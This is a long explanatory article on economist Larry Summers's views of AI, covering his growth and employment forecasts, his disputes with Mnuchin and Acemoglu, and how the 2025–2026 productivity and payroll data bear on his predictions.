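# Larry Summers on artificial intelligence: his economic views and his time on the OpenAI board, 2022–2025

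## What Summers said about ChatGPT, and what he had believed before

Lawrence (Larry) Summers is an American economist. Harvard University gave him tenure in 1983, at 28. He was chief economist of the World Bank from 1991 to 1993, US Treasury secretary under President Clinton from 1999 to 2001, and president of Harvard from 2001 to 2006. In 2009 and 2010 he directed President Obama's National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. He then returned to Harvard as a professor, a post he resigned in February 2026. His record gave weight to his opinion when, in December 2022, he ranked ChatGPT with the wheel and fire. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, nine days earlier. The company put him on its board a year later. As a macroeconomist, Summers already had a theory of why rich economies were growing slowly,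 and a separate worry about machines and jobs.

### Secular stagnation

Summers (2013), in *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*, revived an old phrase, "secular stagnation", for an economy that stays short of demand for years ("secular" here means lasting rather than cyclical). Speaking on 8 November, he reasoned from two puzzles. First, before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 the United States had easy money, reckless lending and households that overestimated their wealth, yet unemployment was not remarkably low, industrial capacity was not under strain, and inflation stayed subdued. Second, the panic was over by late 2009, but four years later the share of adults in work had not risen and output had fallen further behind its potential. He compared the crisis to a country losing 80% of its electricity for a few months. Output would collapse, but one would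 expect it to catch up quickly once power returned, which US output had not done after the panic.

His explanation depended on the real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation. He supposed that the real rate consistent with full employment had fallen to −2% or −3% by the middle of the 2000s. Central banks cannot easily push the quoted rate much below zero, so with inflation at 1.5% the lowest real rate they can reach is about −1.5%. Borrowing would then be too expensive for spending to reach the level that full employment needs. Even a bubble would only lift the economy to normal, and the end of a panic would not bring recovery. Summers offered this as a conjecture and allowed that it might "all be madness". He was more confident by February 2015. In *Reflections on Secular Stagnation* (Summers, 2015), he called this stagnation the "profound macroeconomic challenge of the next 20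 years" for the industrial world.

In this account, the problem is too little spending. Inventors need not have run out of ideas, and productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked, need not stay low. The Hub, a Canadian outlet, confused weak demand with these other problems in an undated article that treated secular stagnation as a general "two-percent trap" and ChatGPT as a way out. Better technology raises what an economy can produce, but it would fix a shortage of demand only if it also led firms and households to spend more.

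Summers moved away from the low-rate forecast for reasons unrelated to AI. On 12 April 2023, at The Economic Club of New York (2023), Glenn Hubbard, a Columbia University economist and former White House adviser, asked him about the IMF's view that low rates would return. Summers defended the theory as an account of the decades before the pandemic, but he now expected higher rates because governments had larger debts and deficits and because resilience and the green transition required heavy investment.

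### Automation and the quarrel with Mnuchin

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, a lecture to the National Bureau of Economic Research on 24 July 2013, Summers (2013) turned from the aftermath of the crisis to "the broader technological forces" that would shape the economy over the long term. The title plays on a 1930 essay by John Maynard Keynes, who forecast that incomes would rise eightfold within a century. Summers thought Keynes had done "pretty well" on that point, as Conversable Economist (2014) quoted him, but he was more troubled by employment and the distribution of income. In the blog post *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech*, The Grumpy Economist (2014) was tempted to call the talk "neo-Luddite" because it expressed a fear that information technology, unlike every earlier wave of invention, would be really bad for workers.

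Four years later, the same concern led Summers to criticize a successor at the Treasury. On 24 March 2017, Mike Allen of the news site Axios asked Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's Treasury secretary, about AI displacing American workers. Mnuchin said that was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on my radar screen". Summers (2017) responded within three days, comparing this view to climate change denial and creationism. He argued that AI was already enabling autonomous vehicles, which would affect millions of driving jobs within 15 years "even on conservative projections", and was changing retailing, banking and medical care. He added that almost every economist who had studied the matter thought technology had affected wages and employment more than trade had. He believed technological change was a net good, but found it "much less clear" whether it would create as many jobs as it destroyed,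 given the long decline in employment among adults and especially among men.

Mnuchin and Summers disagreed partly because they defined AI differently. According to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), Mnuchin thought of AI as robots like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and described self-driving cars as "computers and using real technology we have today". His definition therefore excluded Summers's main example. The economist Brad DeLong thought most of their differences were matters of emphasis, and noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Problems* (2017) how narrowly Mnuchin had framed the issue. Even so, Summers had the stronger argument on substance. That same week, Fortune (2017) reported a study which found that each additional robot in the American workforce between 1990 and 2007 had eliminated 6.2 jobs, so automation was already measurably harming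 some workers. As for AI in Mnuchin's narrow sense, a program that could attempt the work of lawyers and essayists arrived five years and eight months after the interview.

Summers's own 15-year prediction, which runs to 2032, has been less secure. In a December 2023 call hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2023), he conceded that autonomous vehicles had been "two years away for the last 10".

### From the wheel and fire to the "cognitive class"

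OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Summers discussed it on Bloomberg television on 9 December. Harvard Kennedy School (2022), in a notice of the interview, paraphrased him as saying that the advance "could be in line with" the invention of the wheel and the discovery of fire. Later retellings of this well-known comparison tend to drop the "could". Summers made similar comparisons himself in 2024, to the wheel at the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers* and to fire in an interview with Walker, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*. Both times he argued that AI, unlike them, might improve itself. The Hub reports that he also put ChatGPT on a par with the printing press and electricity, and quotes him calling it "a profound thing for humanity" that would bring "a profound change" in how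 everyone works.

This was a much bigger claim than others were making that month. A student sent the political scientist Daniel Drezner ChatGPT's answer to one of Drezner's paper assignments. In *Have We Reached the Game-Changing Moment on AI?*, Drezner wrote that it was neither a great paper nor the worst he had read that semester, and called the output "competent bullshit". He expected slower and more marginal disruption than many were claiming. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Drezner quoted, went as far as comparing the technology to the iPhone and the desktop computer.

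In the following months Summers said more specifically who would feel the effects of AI, but he became less certain about when. According to SIEPR's *Lawrence Summers on the U.S. economy* (2023), he told an audience at Stanford University on 3 March 2023 that nobody would know for a long time what generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) would do to jobs. He cited Paul David, the economic historian who traced the decades between the invention of electricity and its economic benefits. He then asked whether AI would sooner replace bond dealers or gardeners, and noted that few gardeners were in the room.

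Summers's phrase "cognitive class" dates from April 2023. Harvard Kennedy School (2023) lists a Bloomberg interview of 7 April in which he explained why ChatGPT might be pushing that class out. Confino (2023) quotes his post on X from the same month, "More and more, I think ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class." He expected it to take over doctors' work of hearing symptoms and making diagnoses before it changed what nurses do. He told Hubbard on 12 April that it would also disrupt traders before salespeople, because it could not form relationships in the same way. His head teaching fellow had given ChatGPT the previous term's take-home exam, and its answers would have placed it in the top 5% of a class of fairly advanced Harvard students.

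In the April conversation, Summers departed from what he had said at Stanford about timing. A student had written to him that the comparison with electricity was misleading, because generators were costly to build and steam-powered factories were costly to refit, whereas the student was already doing remarkable things with ChatGPT in a dormitory room. Summers called this "a very important point" and said AI might spread much faster than most innovations. Hubbard disagreed. He thought electricity had been delayed less by the need to refit buildings than by how slowly business organisations changed, and that a chatbot would not remove that obstacle. By December Summers had taken a position between the two. He told the Kennedy School's alumni that new technologies take longer to arrive than people expect and then move faster than they thought possible. He also said it was unresolved whether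 AI was a once-a-decade, once-a-century or once-a-millennium development, the last of which would put it alongside the wheel and fire.

Summers's statements about ChatGPT extend his earlier views more than they reverse them. He had held since at least 2013 that technology would shape the long run, and in 2017 he named medicine and banking among the fields that AI was transforming. Secular stagnation was a theory of demand, so he could keep or drop it without changing his mind about ChatGPT. He did make larger claims for AI, which he first called a bigger force than trade agreements and later said might rival fire. He also changed his view of who stood to lose. In 2017 his examples were drivers and men without work, but in 2023 he told Hubbard that he was "not so worried" about AI leaving the less skilled behind. In a Bloomberg interview that Confino quotes, he said that earlier machines had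 displaced cotton pickers and telephone operators, whereas AI put the people who write articles, and their friends, more at risk.

### Was ChatGPT a general-purpose technology?

Economists call inventions of the rank Summers had in mind general-purpose technologies. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. These three criteria go back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which The Economist's *The AI boom* summarises.

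Summers does not use the term "general-purpose technology" in any of his quoted remarks from 2022 and 2023. The Hub placed his comparison in a discussion of general-purpose technologies, Drezner had applied the label to AI in general, and Hubbard brought it up in the April 2023 conversation. The Kennedy School's paraphrase doesn't show exactly what Summers said on air on 9 December. Still, the label fits his meaning well enough, since electricity and the printing press are standard examples of such technologies.

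It matters because most useful inventions have a more modest effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, uses the light bulb as an example. Cheap bulbs let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed them. Once every workplace had them, the gain stopped growing. Suppose output per hour is rising by 1.5% a year and bulbs add a total of 5% over ten years. Growth runs at about 2% for that decade and then returns to 1.5%, leaving the country 5% richer than it would have been without bulbs.

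Their contrasting case is the dynamo, the machine that turns the motion of a steam engine into electric current. At its simplest, it replaced the belts and shafts that carried power around a factory and saved energy, a gain like the light bulb's. But because wires could run where belts couldn't, factory owners could also place machines to suit the work, and the new layouts raised productivity again. Each further invention starts its own ten-year climb before the last one has levelled off, and improvements in the core technology keep raising the level the economy is climbing towards. Growth can stay high for as long as this chain of inventions continues. They acknowledge that the line between the two cases is not perfectly sharp, since the light bulb also led to further invention when demand for lighting helped bring about central power stations.

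By this standard, ChatGPT in December 2022 met one of the three criteria, improvement, and had only the prospect of meeting the other two. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. Size alone proves little, since a larger model also costs more to run. But Baily and colleagues report that better algorithms were halving the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months, which is improvement in the economist's sense.

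Adoption was fast but shallow. On 5 December, five days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a million users in a post transcribed in Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News*. People were trying ChatGPT out, and it was not yet fit for much unsupervised work. In another exchange in the collection, it accepted 4 as the solution of 2x + 5 = 15, and then agreed that 8 + 5 makes 15. Further inventions had hardly begun. In the scheme of Baily and colleagues, ChatGPT was itself one of them, a new and easier way of using existing language models.

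By mid-2025 there was evidence on all three counts. Surveys of adoption seemed to conflict, with the US Census Bureau finding that about 9% of firms used AI and the consultancy McKinsey finding 72%. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample, made up mostly of small firms, whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, while McKinsey asks mainly large companies whether they use it in any function at all. Individuals had moved ahead of their employers. Another survey found that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. This pattern bears out what the student argued in April 2023 about people in dormitory rooms and what Hubbard argued about organisations.

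The further inventions included programming assistants, software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and tools for drafting clinical notes. Baily and colleagues concluded that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and, like the microscope, a method of invention that makes research more productive.

In late 2026 AI meets all three criteria. More than a billion people use it, and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which strengthens the comparison with the microscope as well. This doesn't show when the economic gains will come. Large productivity gains in factories came about two decades after electrification began, and Baily and colleagues expect AI's contribution to growth to depend on how quickly firms reorganise around it.

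## How much faster could AI make the economy grow?

Summers expects more of AI than of electricity because he thinks AI can improve itself. He made the economic argument in his October 2024 interview with Walker, a podcast host, and again in a September 2025 conversation with the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier. Both times he expected growth well below the rates many AI researchers had in mind.

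### The self-improvement argument

Summers starts from the premise that technology drives the turning points of history. He told Walker that the people alive today are 7% of everyone who has ever lived, yet humanity had produced two-thirds of all the GDP in its history during his lifetime. Over the next 50 years, he said, it might produce three times as much as in all the time before. These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because compounding alone would have led an economy that had always grown at 1.6% a year to produce two-thirds of its total output in the latest 70 years. His better evidence is that the growth rate has undergone a lasting change before. It was close to zero for most of history and rose for good with the Industrial Revolution.

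His second premise is that "fire doesn't make more fire, electricity doesn't make more electricity", whereas AI can make better AI. This contrast is slightly overstated, since electric motors drive the machines that make electric motors, and engineers have long used computers to design chips. But people still did most of the thinking. If AI does the research, an improvement in AI also increases the research effort that goes into the next one.

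Such a loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose AI becomes twice as good, which triples the effective research effort, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. The next doubling then takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates. If the same improvement raises research effort by only 50%, the next doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows. Summers gave no figures for either effect.

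Parts of research may also resist automation. Summers told Walker he would be surprised if, within five years, AI took over less than 25% or more than 75% of what AI researchers were then spending their time on. If AI did its share instantly and researchers spent the saved time on the rest, they would get through a third more research at 25% and four times as much at 75%. Any further speedup would depend on the remaining tasks, however capable the AI became. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, credits Jones (2025) with a similar warning about bottlenecks in research, but it also describes a 2026 growth model in which automation overcomes them if it advances fast enough.

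In 2024 Summers called a "qualitative acceleration in the rate of progress" very possible. In 2025 he told Brunnermeier that self-improvement at least raised the probability of a profound discontinuity within a decade, and that he was open to the idea of a very large acceleration but not confident of it. He was surer that a new era of progress had begun, and had "become convinced" of this with quite high probability.

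He described that era by comparing three lifetimes. His grandmother, who died in 1973, saw the arrival of electric light, indoor plumbing, cinema, radio and television. When she was young, almost every woman could expect to lose a child, a nephew or a niece, but by the end of her life such deaths were rare. Travelling from New York to Tokyo had become quicker than travelling from New York to Miami had once been. In his own 70 years, Summers said, houses had grown larger and computers and mobile phones had appeared, but ordinary life had changed far less. He expected his one-year-old granddaughter to see change on a scale similar to what his grandmother saw.

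This is a smaller claim than the talk of self-improvement suggests, because it describes a return to a pace of change that people have already lived through. It also depends on the life sciences and cheaper energy, not just AI. Summers said that leading AI researchers tended to talk about 10% productivity growth and would find his views limited, while conventional economists expected less than he did.

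### Why fast-growing sectors lose weight

Walker asked Summers for the best economic argument against growth rates that rise every year. Summers gave the example of farming. Farmers became enormously more productive and food became cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so agriculture shrank as a share of the economy and its further progress mattered less and less to the economy as a whole. His second example, taken from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, was lighting, which improved by 8% to 10% a year for many decades. Children now play baseball at night, but nobody regards lighting as an important industry today, though candlemaking was one in the 19th century.

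Both cases depend on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to price. When it is below one, a fall in price increases purchases too little to make up for the lower price, so spending on the product falls. Activities that improve slowly then take a growing share of spending as those that improve quickly become cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect. Summers's extreme example of a slow activity was 20 minutes of intimacy between two people, which will always take 20 minutes.

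The effect on growth is a matter of averages. Overall productivity growth is the average of the growth rates of the sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. Take a sector with 20% of spending in which productivity grows by 20% a year, while everything else grows by 1%:

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 1% = 4.8%

If the fast sector's share falls to 5%, the sum becomes:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

The fast sector is improving as quickly as before, but the economy has lost more than half of its growth.

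How soon this happens depends on the elasticity. If prices follow productivity, the fast sector's output becomes about 16% cheaper each year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share of spending falls from 20% to 5% in about 18 years. With an elasticity of exactly one, the share stays at 20% and the economy keeps growing at 4.8% a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, the share rises to 54% after 18 years, and the economy is then growing by more than 11% a year.

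In 2024 Summers treated the brake as almost inevitable, except for products with highly elastic demand. A year later he told Brunnermeier that anyone highly confident about whether the elasticities for new technologies would be above or below one in the very long run was "very likely making a mistake". He was answering a question about jobs, but the point also applies to growth, and it makes the brake less certain than he had suggested.

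The slow sectors also stop holding back growth if AI speeds them up. With the fast sector at 5% of spending, doubling its growth from 20% to 40% lifts total growth only from 1.95% to 2.95%. Raising growth in everything else from 1% to 3% instead lifts the total to 3.85%. On these numbers, AI that made builders, nurses and teachers somewhat more productive would raise growth more than AI that doubled the pace of progress in software.

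The same arithmetic explains his doubts about explosive growth. Walker asked about growth ten times faster than today's, which Summers translated into productivity doubling every four years, or growing about 19% a year. He found that "hard to imagine" because putting up a building or making a plan takes a certain amount of time. If 95% of spending went to sectors growing at 1%, the other 5% would have to grow by about 360% a year to reach 19% overall. Growth that fast would therefore require AI to transform nearly everything people spend money on, including construction and care.

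Some later work supports him. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are "extremely bullish" about AI's abilities, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They were responding to forecasts like that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's institute, models a very wide range of outcomes. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is still below the rate that Summers found hard to imagine.

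### The dispute with Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets economists calculate the gain to the whole economy from the share of tasks that become cheaper and the average saving on each.

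The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks on average, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so the tasks become about 14% cheaper. Multiplied together, the inputs give the result:

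0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an early draft, quotes a main estimate of 0.71% and an adjusted one of less than 0.55%. Acemoglu made the adjustment because he thinks early studies measured AI on easy tasks and that it will save less on hard ones.

Other economists have put different numbers into the formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that 60% of GDP was exposed, that firms could profitably automate half of it, and that AI would save 40% of labour costs. With a labour share of 57%, they estimated a gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies an exposed share of 19.9% by a productivity boost of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives roughly 20%. This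 calculation is hard to accept because it ignores whether automation is profitable and treats a productivity boost as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. Using 64% in the formula reduces the gain to about 7%, and including Acemoglu's 23% for profitability reduces it to below 2%.

Summers told Walker that he had huge respect for Acemoglu but that the analysis entirely left out the possibility of faster progress in science and the social sciences and of better decisions. He compared the analysis to IBM's supposed forecast of a world market for five mainframe computers (a story that is probably apocryphal) and to AT&T's failure to imagine a million mobile phones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint and argues that greater use of computing in research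 could by itself double productivity growth.

Summers is right that Acemoglu's forecast leaves out faster science, and that omission could matter more than any of the forecast's inputs. If faster science added one percentage point a year to productivity growth, the gain over a decade would exceed 10%, about sixteen times Acemoglu's total. But Summers offered no estimate of his own, and the fact that older forecasts proved too low doesn't show that Acemoglu's is too low. AI's recent results in mathematics show that research has become faster in at least one field, but a theorem can take a long time to lower anybody's costs, and Acemoglu's forecast covers only ten years.

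Acemoglu's estimate had changed little by 2026. In April, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he did not expect widespread automation in the next few years. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that his estimate was still about 0.55% over the decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and a gain in GDP of 1% to 1.5%. He said that truly huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He doubted that AGI was near, because current models performed badly on too many parts of real work. In October, in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" but suspected that AI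 companies were building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Summers and Acemoglu therefore disagree more about how capable AI will become, and how soon, than about economics.

### How his forecasts have fared

Summers's forecast about AI researchers runs to October 2029. The most detailed outside evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster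 growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This is the kind of feedback Summers described, but the evidence has gaps. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Much of the data also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than most work.

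In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

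None of this measures the share of researchers' time that Summers was estimating. But with AI already writing most of the code at a leading laboratory, his lower bound of 25% looks safe, and his upper bound of 75% is more likely than the lower one to prove wrong before 2029. He deserves only modest credit for a range that wide. A bolder remark he made to Brunnermeier in September 2025 has held up less well. He said that leading AI companies expected AI to replace a substantial part of their programmers and researchers within months rather than years. More than a year later, the DeepMind figures show people working alongside AI on most changes.

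He also told Walker that chips would probably limit AI in the near term and energy in the somewhat longer run. He was right about chips. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that the data-centre boom had raised the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips. Summers gave no date for energy, so that prediction remains open. Before making either prediction, he had stressed the need for new ideas, including more efficient ways to use computing power, and METR's finding about compute suggests that he was right to do so.

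He was cautious about the economy as a whole, telling a Hong Kong audience in March 2024 that he did not expect AI to bring a "productivity miracle" within three to five years (Daniel 2024, *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member*). He cited the productivity J-curve, the idea that a new technology takes years of work before it adds much to measured output. His example was again self-driving cars, on which tens of thousands of people had worked for years without adding anything to the output statistics.

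The shorter version of that forecast ends in March 2027, and so far it has held up. US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.5% or so typical of the 2010s, but not a productivity miracle. Quarterly figures vary too much to test the forecast. The annualised rate of 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) looks like a boom, but the first estimate for the previous quarter, which Newsroom America reported in August, was 1.4%. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, judged that AI had so far had little effect on aggregate productivity. They attributed the recent pickup to factors that probably predated the spread of generative AI.

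Summers sounded more hopeful by September 2025. Brunnermeier raised the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in the 1980s that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Summers replied that businesses had been investing in computers for a decade or more when Solow said this, whereas AI was in its second or third year. He preferred a comparison with 1995, when Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan concluded, largely from anecdotes, that productivity was about to accelerate and adjusted monetary policy accordingly. Summers thought the anecdotes about AI were substantially better, stronger and more widespread than Greenspan's.

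Greenspan was right. Growth in output per hour roughly doubled, to nearly 3% a year over the following decade. A year after Summers spoke, there was no comparable acceleration in the US figures, only a modest improvement that probably had other causes. The comparison with 1995 is also hard to reconcile with his forecast of March 2024, because he never said how much growth would count as a miracle. If growth accelerated by early 2027 as much as it did in the 1990s, the comparison would prove right, but the March 2024 forecast might prove wrong. Summers did not promise Brunnermeier a repeat of 1995, and he pointed out that there had been other moments with plenty of anecdotes.

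## Jobs, redistribution and the role of government

Summers made his boldest claim about work in Hong Kong in March 2024, at the same appearance in which he played down a productivity miracle. He said AI "offers the prospect of not replacing some forms of human labor, but almost all". A government that expected this would have to rethink how it raises money and whom it supports, but most of Summers's proposals since then suit a future with less disruption.

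### Which work, and how soon

According to Daniel, the work Summers had in mind ranged from building homes to diagnosing illness, with white-collar jobs especially exposed. Summers spoke of this as a prospect "over the next generation", which suggests 25 or 30 years. Daniel's paraphrase, that AI will eventually be able to do nearly every human job, is firmer than the words he quotes. Summers again expected AI to take over diagnosis before nursing, and concluded that emotional intelligence would come to matter more than IQ.

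Earlier in 2024, Summers had described a gentler version of this to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Larry Summers on What Went Wrong on Campus*. He expected employers to put less value on skill at well-understood mental tasks and more on creativity, iconoclasm and dealing with people. On that view, people would still have plenty of work, though it would be different work.

Summers came closest to giving odds in *The Economics of AI*, a December 2024 episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds. He saw an "even money chance" that historians of the two decades to 2040 would treat the arrival of human-like machine intelligence as the main story of the time. He did not expect work to end by then, and guessed that the question of what people would do with all their free time was "a long way down the road". He also rejected the idea that AI would satisfy every want, because beachfront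 property is limited and not everyone can attend the top school.

By September 2025 Summers was less willing to say what would happen to jobs. In *Markus' Academy with Lawrence H. Summers* (Summers, 2025), the conversation with Brunnermeier, he expected AI to replace workers in some fields and make them more valuable in others, depending on the elasticity of demand. If AI doubles what each worker in a field produces and the price of the output halves, an elasticity of 1.5 means that customers buy 2.8 times as much and the field needs 41% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and the field needs 29% fewer workers. Summers could not be sure of the effect on jobs because he thought nobody could be sure of the elasticities in the very long run.

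This reasoning works only while people still do part of the job. Once AI does all of it, the field will employ nobody, however much demand grows. If AI replaced almost all labour within a generation, the elasticities would soon stop mattering for employment. Summers did not withdraw the earlier claim, but he had become more cautious. He told Brunnermeier that leading AI researchers tended to talk about 25% unemployment, and that he would not put things so dramatically.

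### The study with Deming and Ong

Summers also co-wrote *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025), which measures how quickly American occupations have changed since 1880. It uses census records up to 2000, a large annual government survey for 2001 to 2022, and a smaller monthly survey through April 2024.

Their measure, which they call churn, adds up the changes in the share of all jobs held by each of 20 broad occupational groups, counting rises and falls alike as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales fell from 10.8% of jobs to 9.1% and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, adding 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to churn. Because total losses equal total gains, a churn of 10 points means that a net 5% of jobs have shifted between groups.

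The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars displaced railways. The calmest was 1990 to 2017, when people worried about robots. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, had already put occupational churn at a historic low. Deming said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) that he and Summers had expected to write much the same thing, until they saw how much had changed from 2019 onward.

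Some of the largest shifts in the study are these:

| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | over 40% to about 3% | 1880–1970 |
| Professional and managerial | under 10% to about 45% | 1880–2024 |
| Secretaries and other front-office staff | 5.8% to 2.2% | 1990–2024 |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 6.5% to nearly 10% | 2010–2024 |
| Retail sales | 7.5% to 5.7% | 2013–2023 |

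Occupational churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration because it sets 12 years against ten-year periods, giving the mix of occupations more time to change. But churn from 2010 to 2019 had been among the lowest on record, so it did accelerate in the last three years. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether technology or the pandemic was the cause.

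They also pointed to a change in which jobs were growing. In the 2000s, the gains had come at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about two points, and highly paid ones gained slightly more than four.

The strongest example Deming and colleagues give of AI reducing employment predates ChatGPT. Online shops such as Amazon use predictive AI to set prices, recommend products and manage stock, and have taken business from physical stores. The United States lost 850,000 retail sales jobs between 2013 and 2023, while the whole economy gained more than 19 million jobs. Over roughly the same years, however, the number of people stocking shelves and filling orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, which more than made up for the loss. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of online shopping itself, and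 Deming and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

They thought it was too early to see any effect of ChatGPT on employment. Their best guess was that AI would change work broadly but over many decades, as steam and electricity had. In the near term, they thought firms would expect more from knowledge workers rather than replace them. Deming gave the example of a manager who used to want a memo in two days and would soon want it in two hours. Summers made a similar point about keyboards, which almost everyone now uses, though few people still work only as typists.

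The history of farm work gives some reason to doubt what Summers said in Hong Kong, where he spoke of AI replacing almost all forms of labour within a generation. Farm work took 90 years to shrink from over 40% of jobs to about 3%. AI would have to cause a similar decline across the entire workforce in about a third of the time.

### What the payrolls of 2026 show

The best-known evidence since then is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is about 19% smaller than it would have been had it kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. The study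 found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new results, traces the gap mainly to firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. A measure like churn would largely miss it, because churn counts jobs by occupation and not by age, and an occupation that stops hiring graduates but keeps its experienced workers shrinks slowly.

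Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a job market in which firms hire and fire few people, according to Fortune (2026). A general hiring freeze would hurt people looking for a first job, but it would not by itself explain why employment in the same age group grew in occupations less exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of this gap. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of it emerged before generative AI was widely used, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

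Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge that can be written down and taught. If AI is responsible, Summers was right about the kind of work it would affect, since these jobs are close to the "basically-understood cognitive" work he described to Mounk. But the "cognitive class" he thought ChatGPT was coming for also includes experienced professionals, who have so far kept their jobs, so his prediction was too broad. His forecast with Deming and Ong, that firms would expect more of knowledge workers before replacing them, also fits experienced workers better than beginners.

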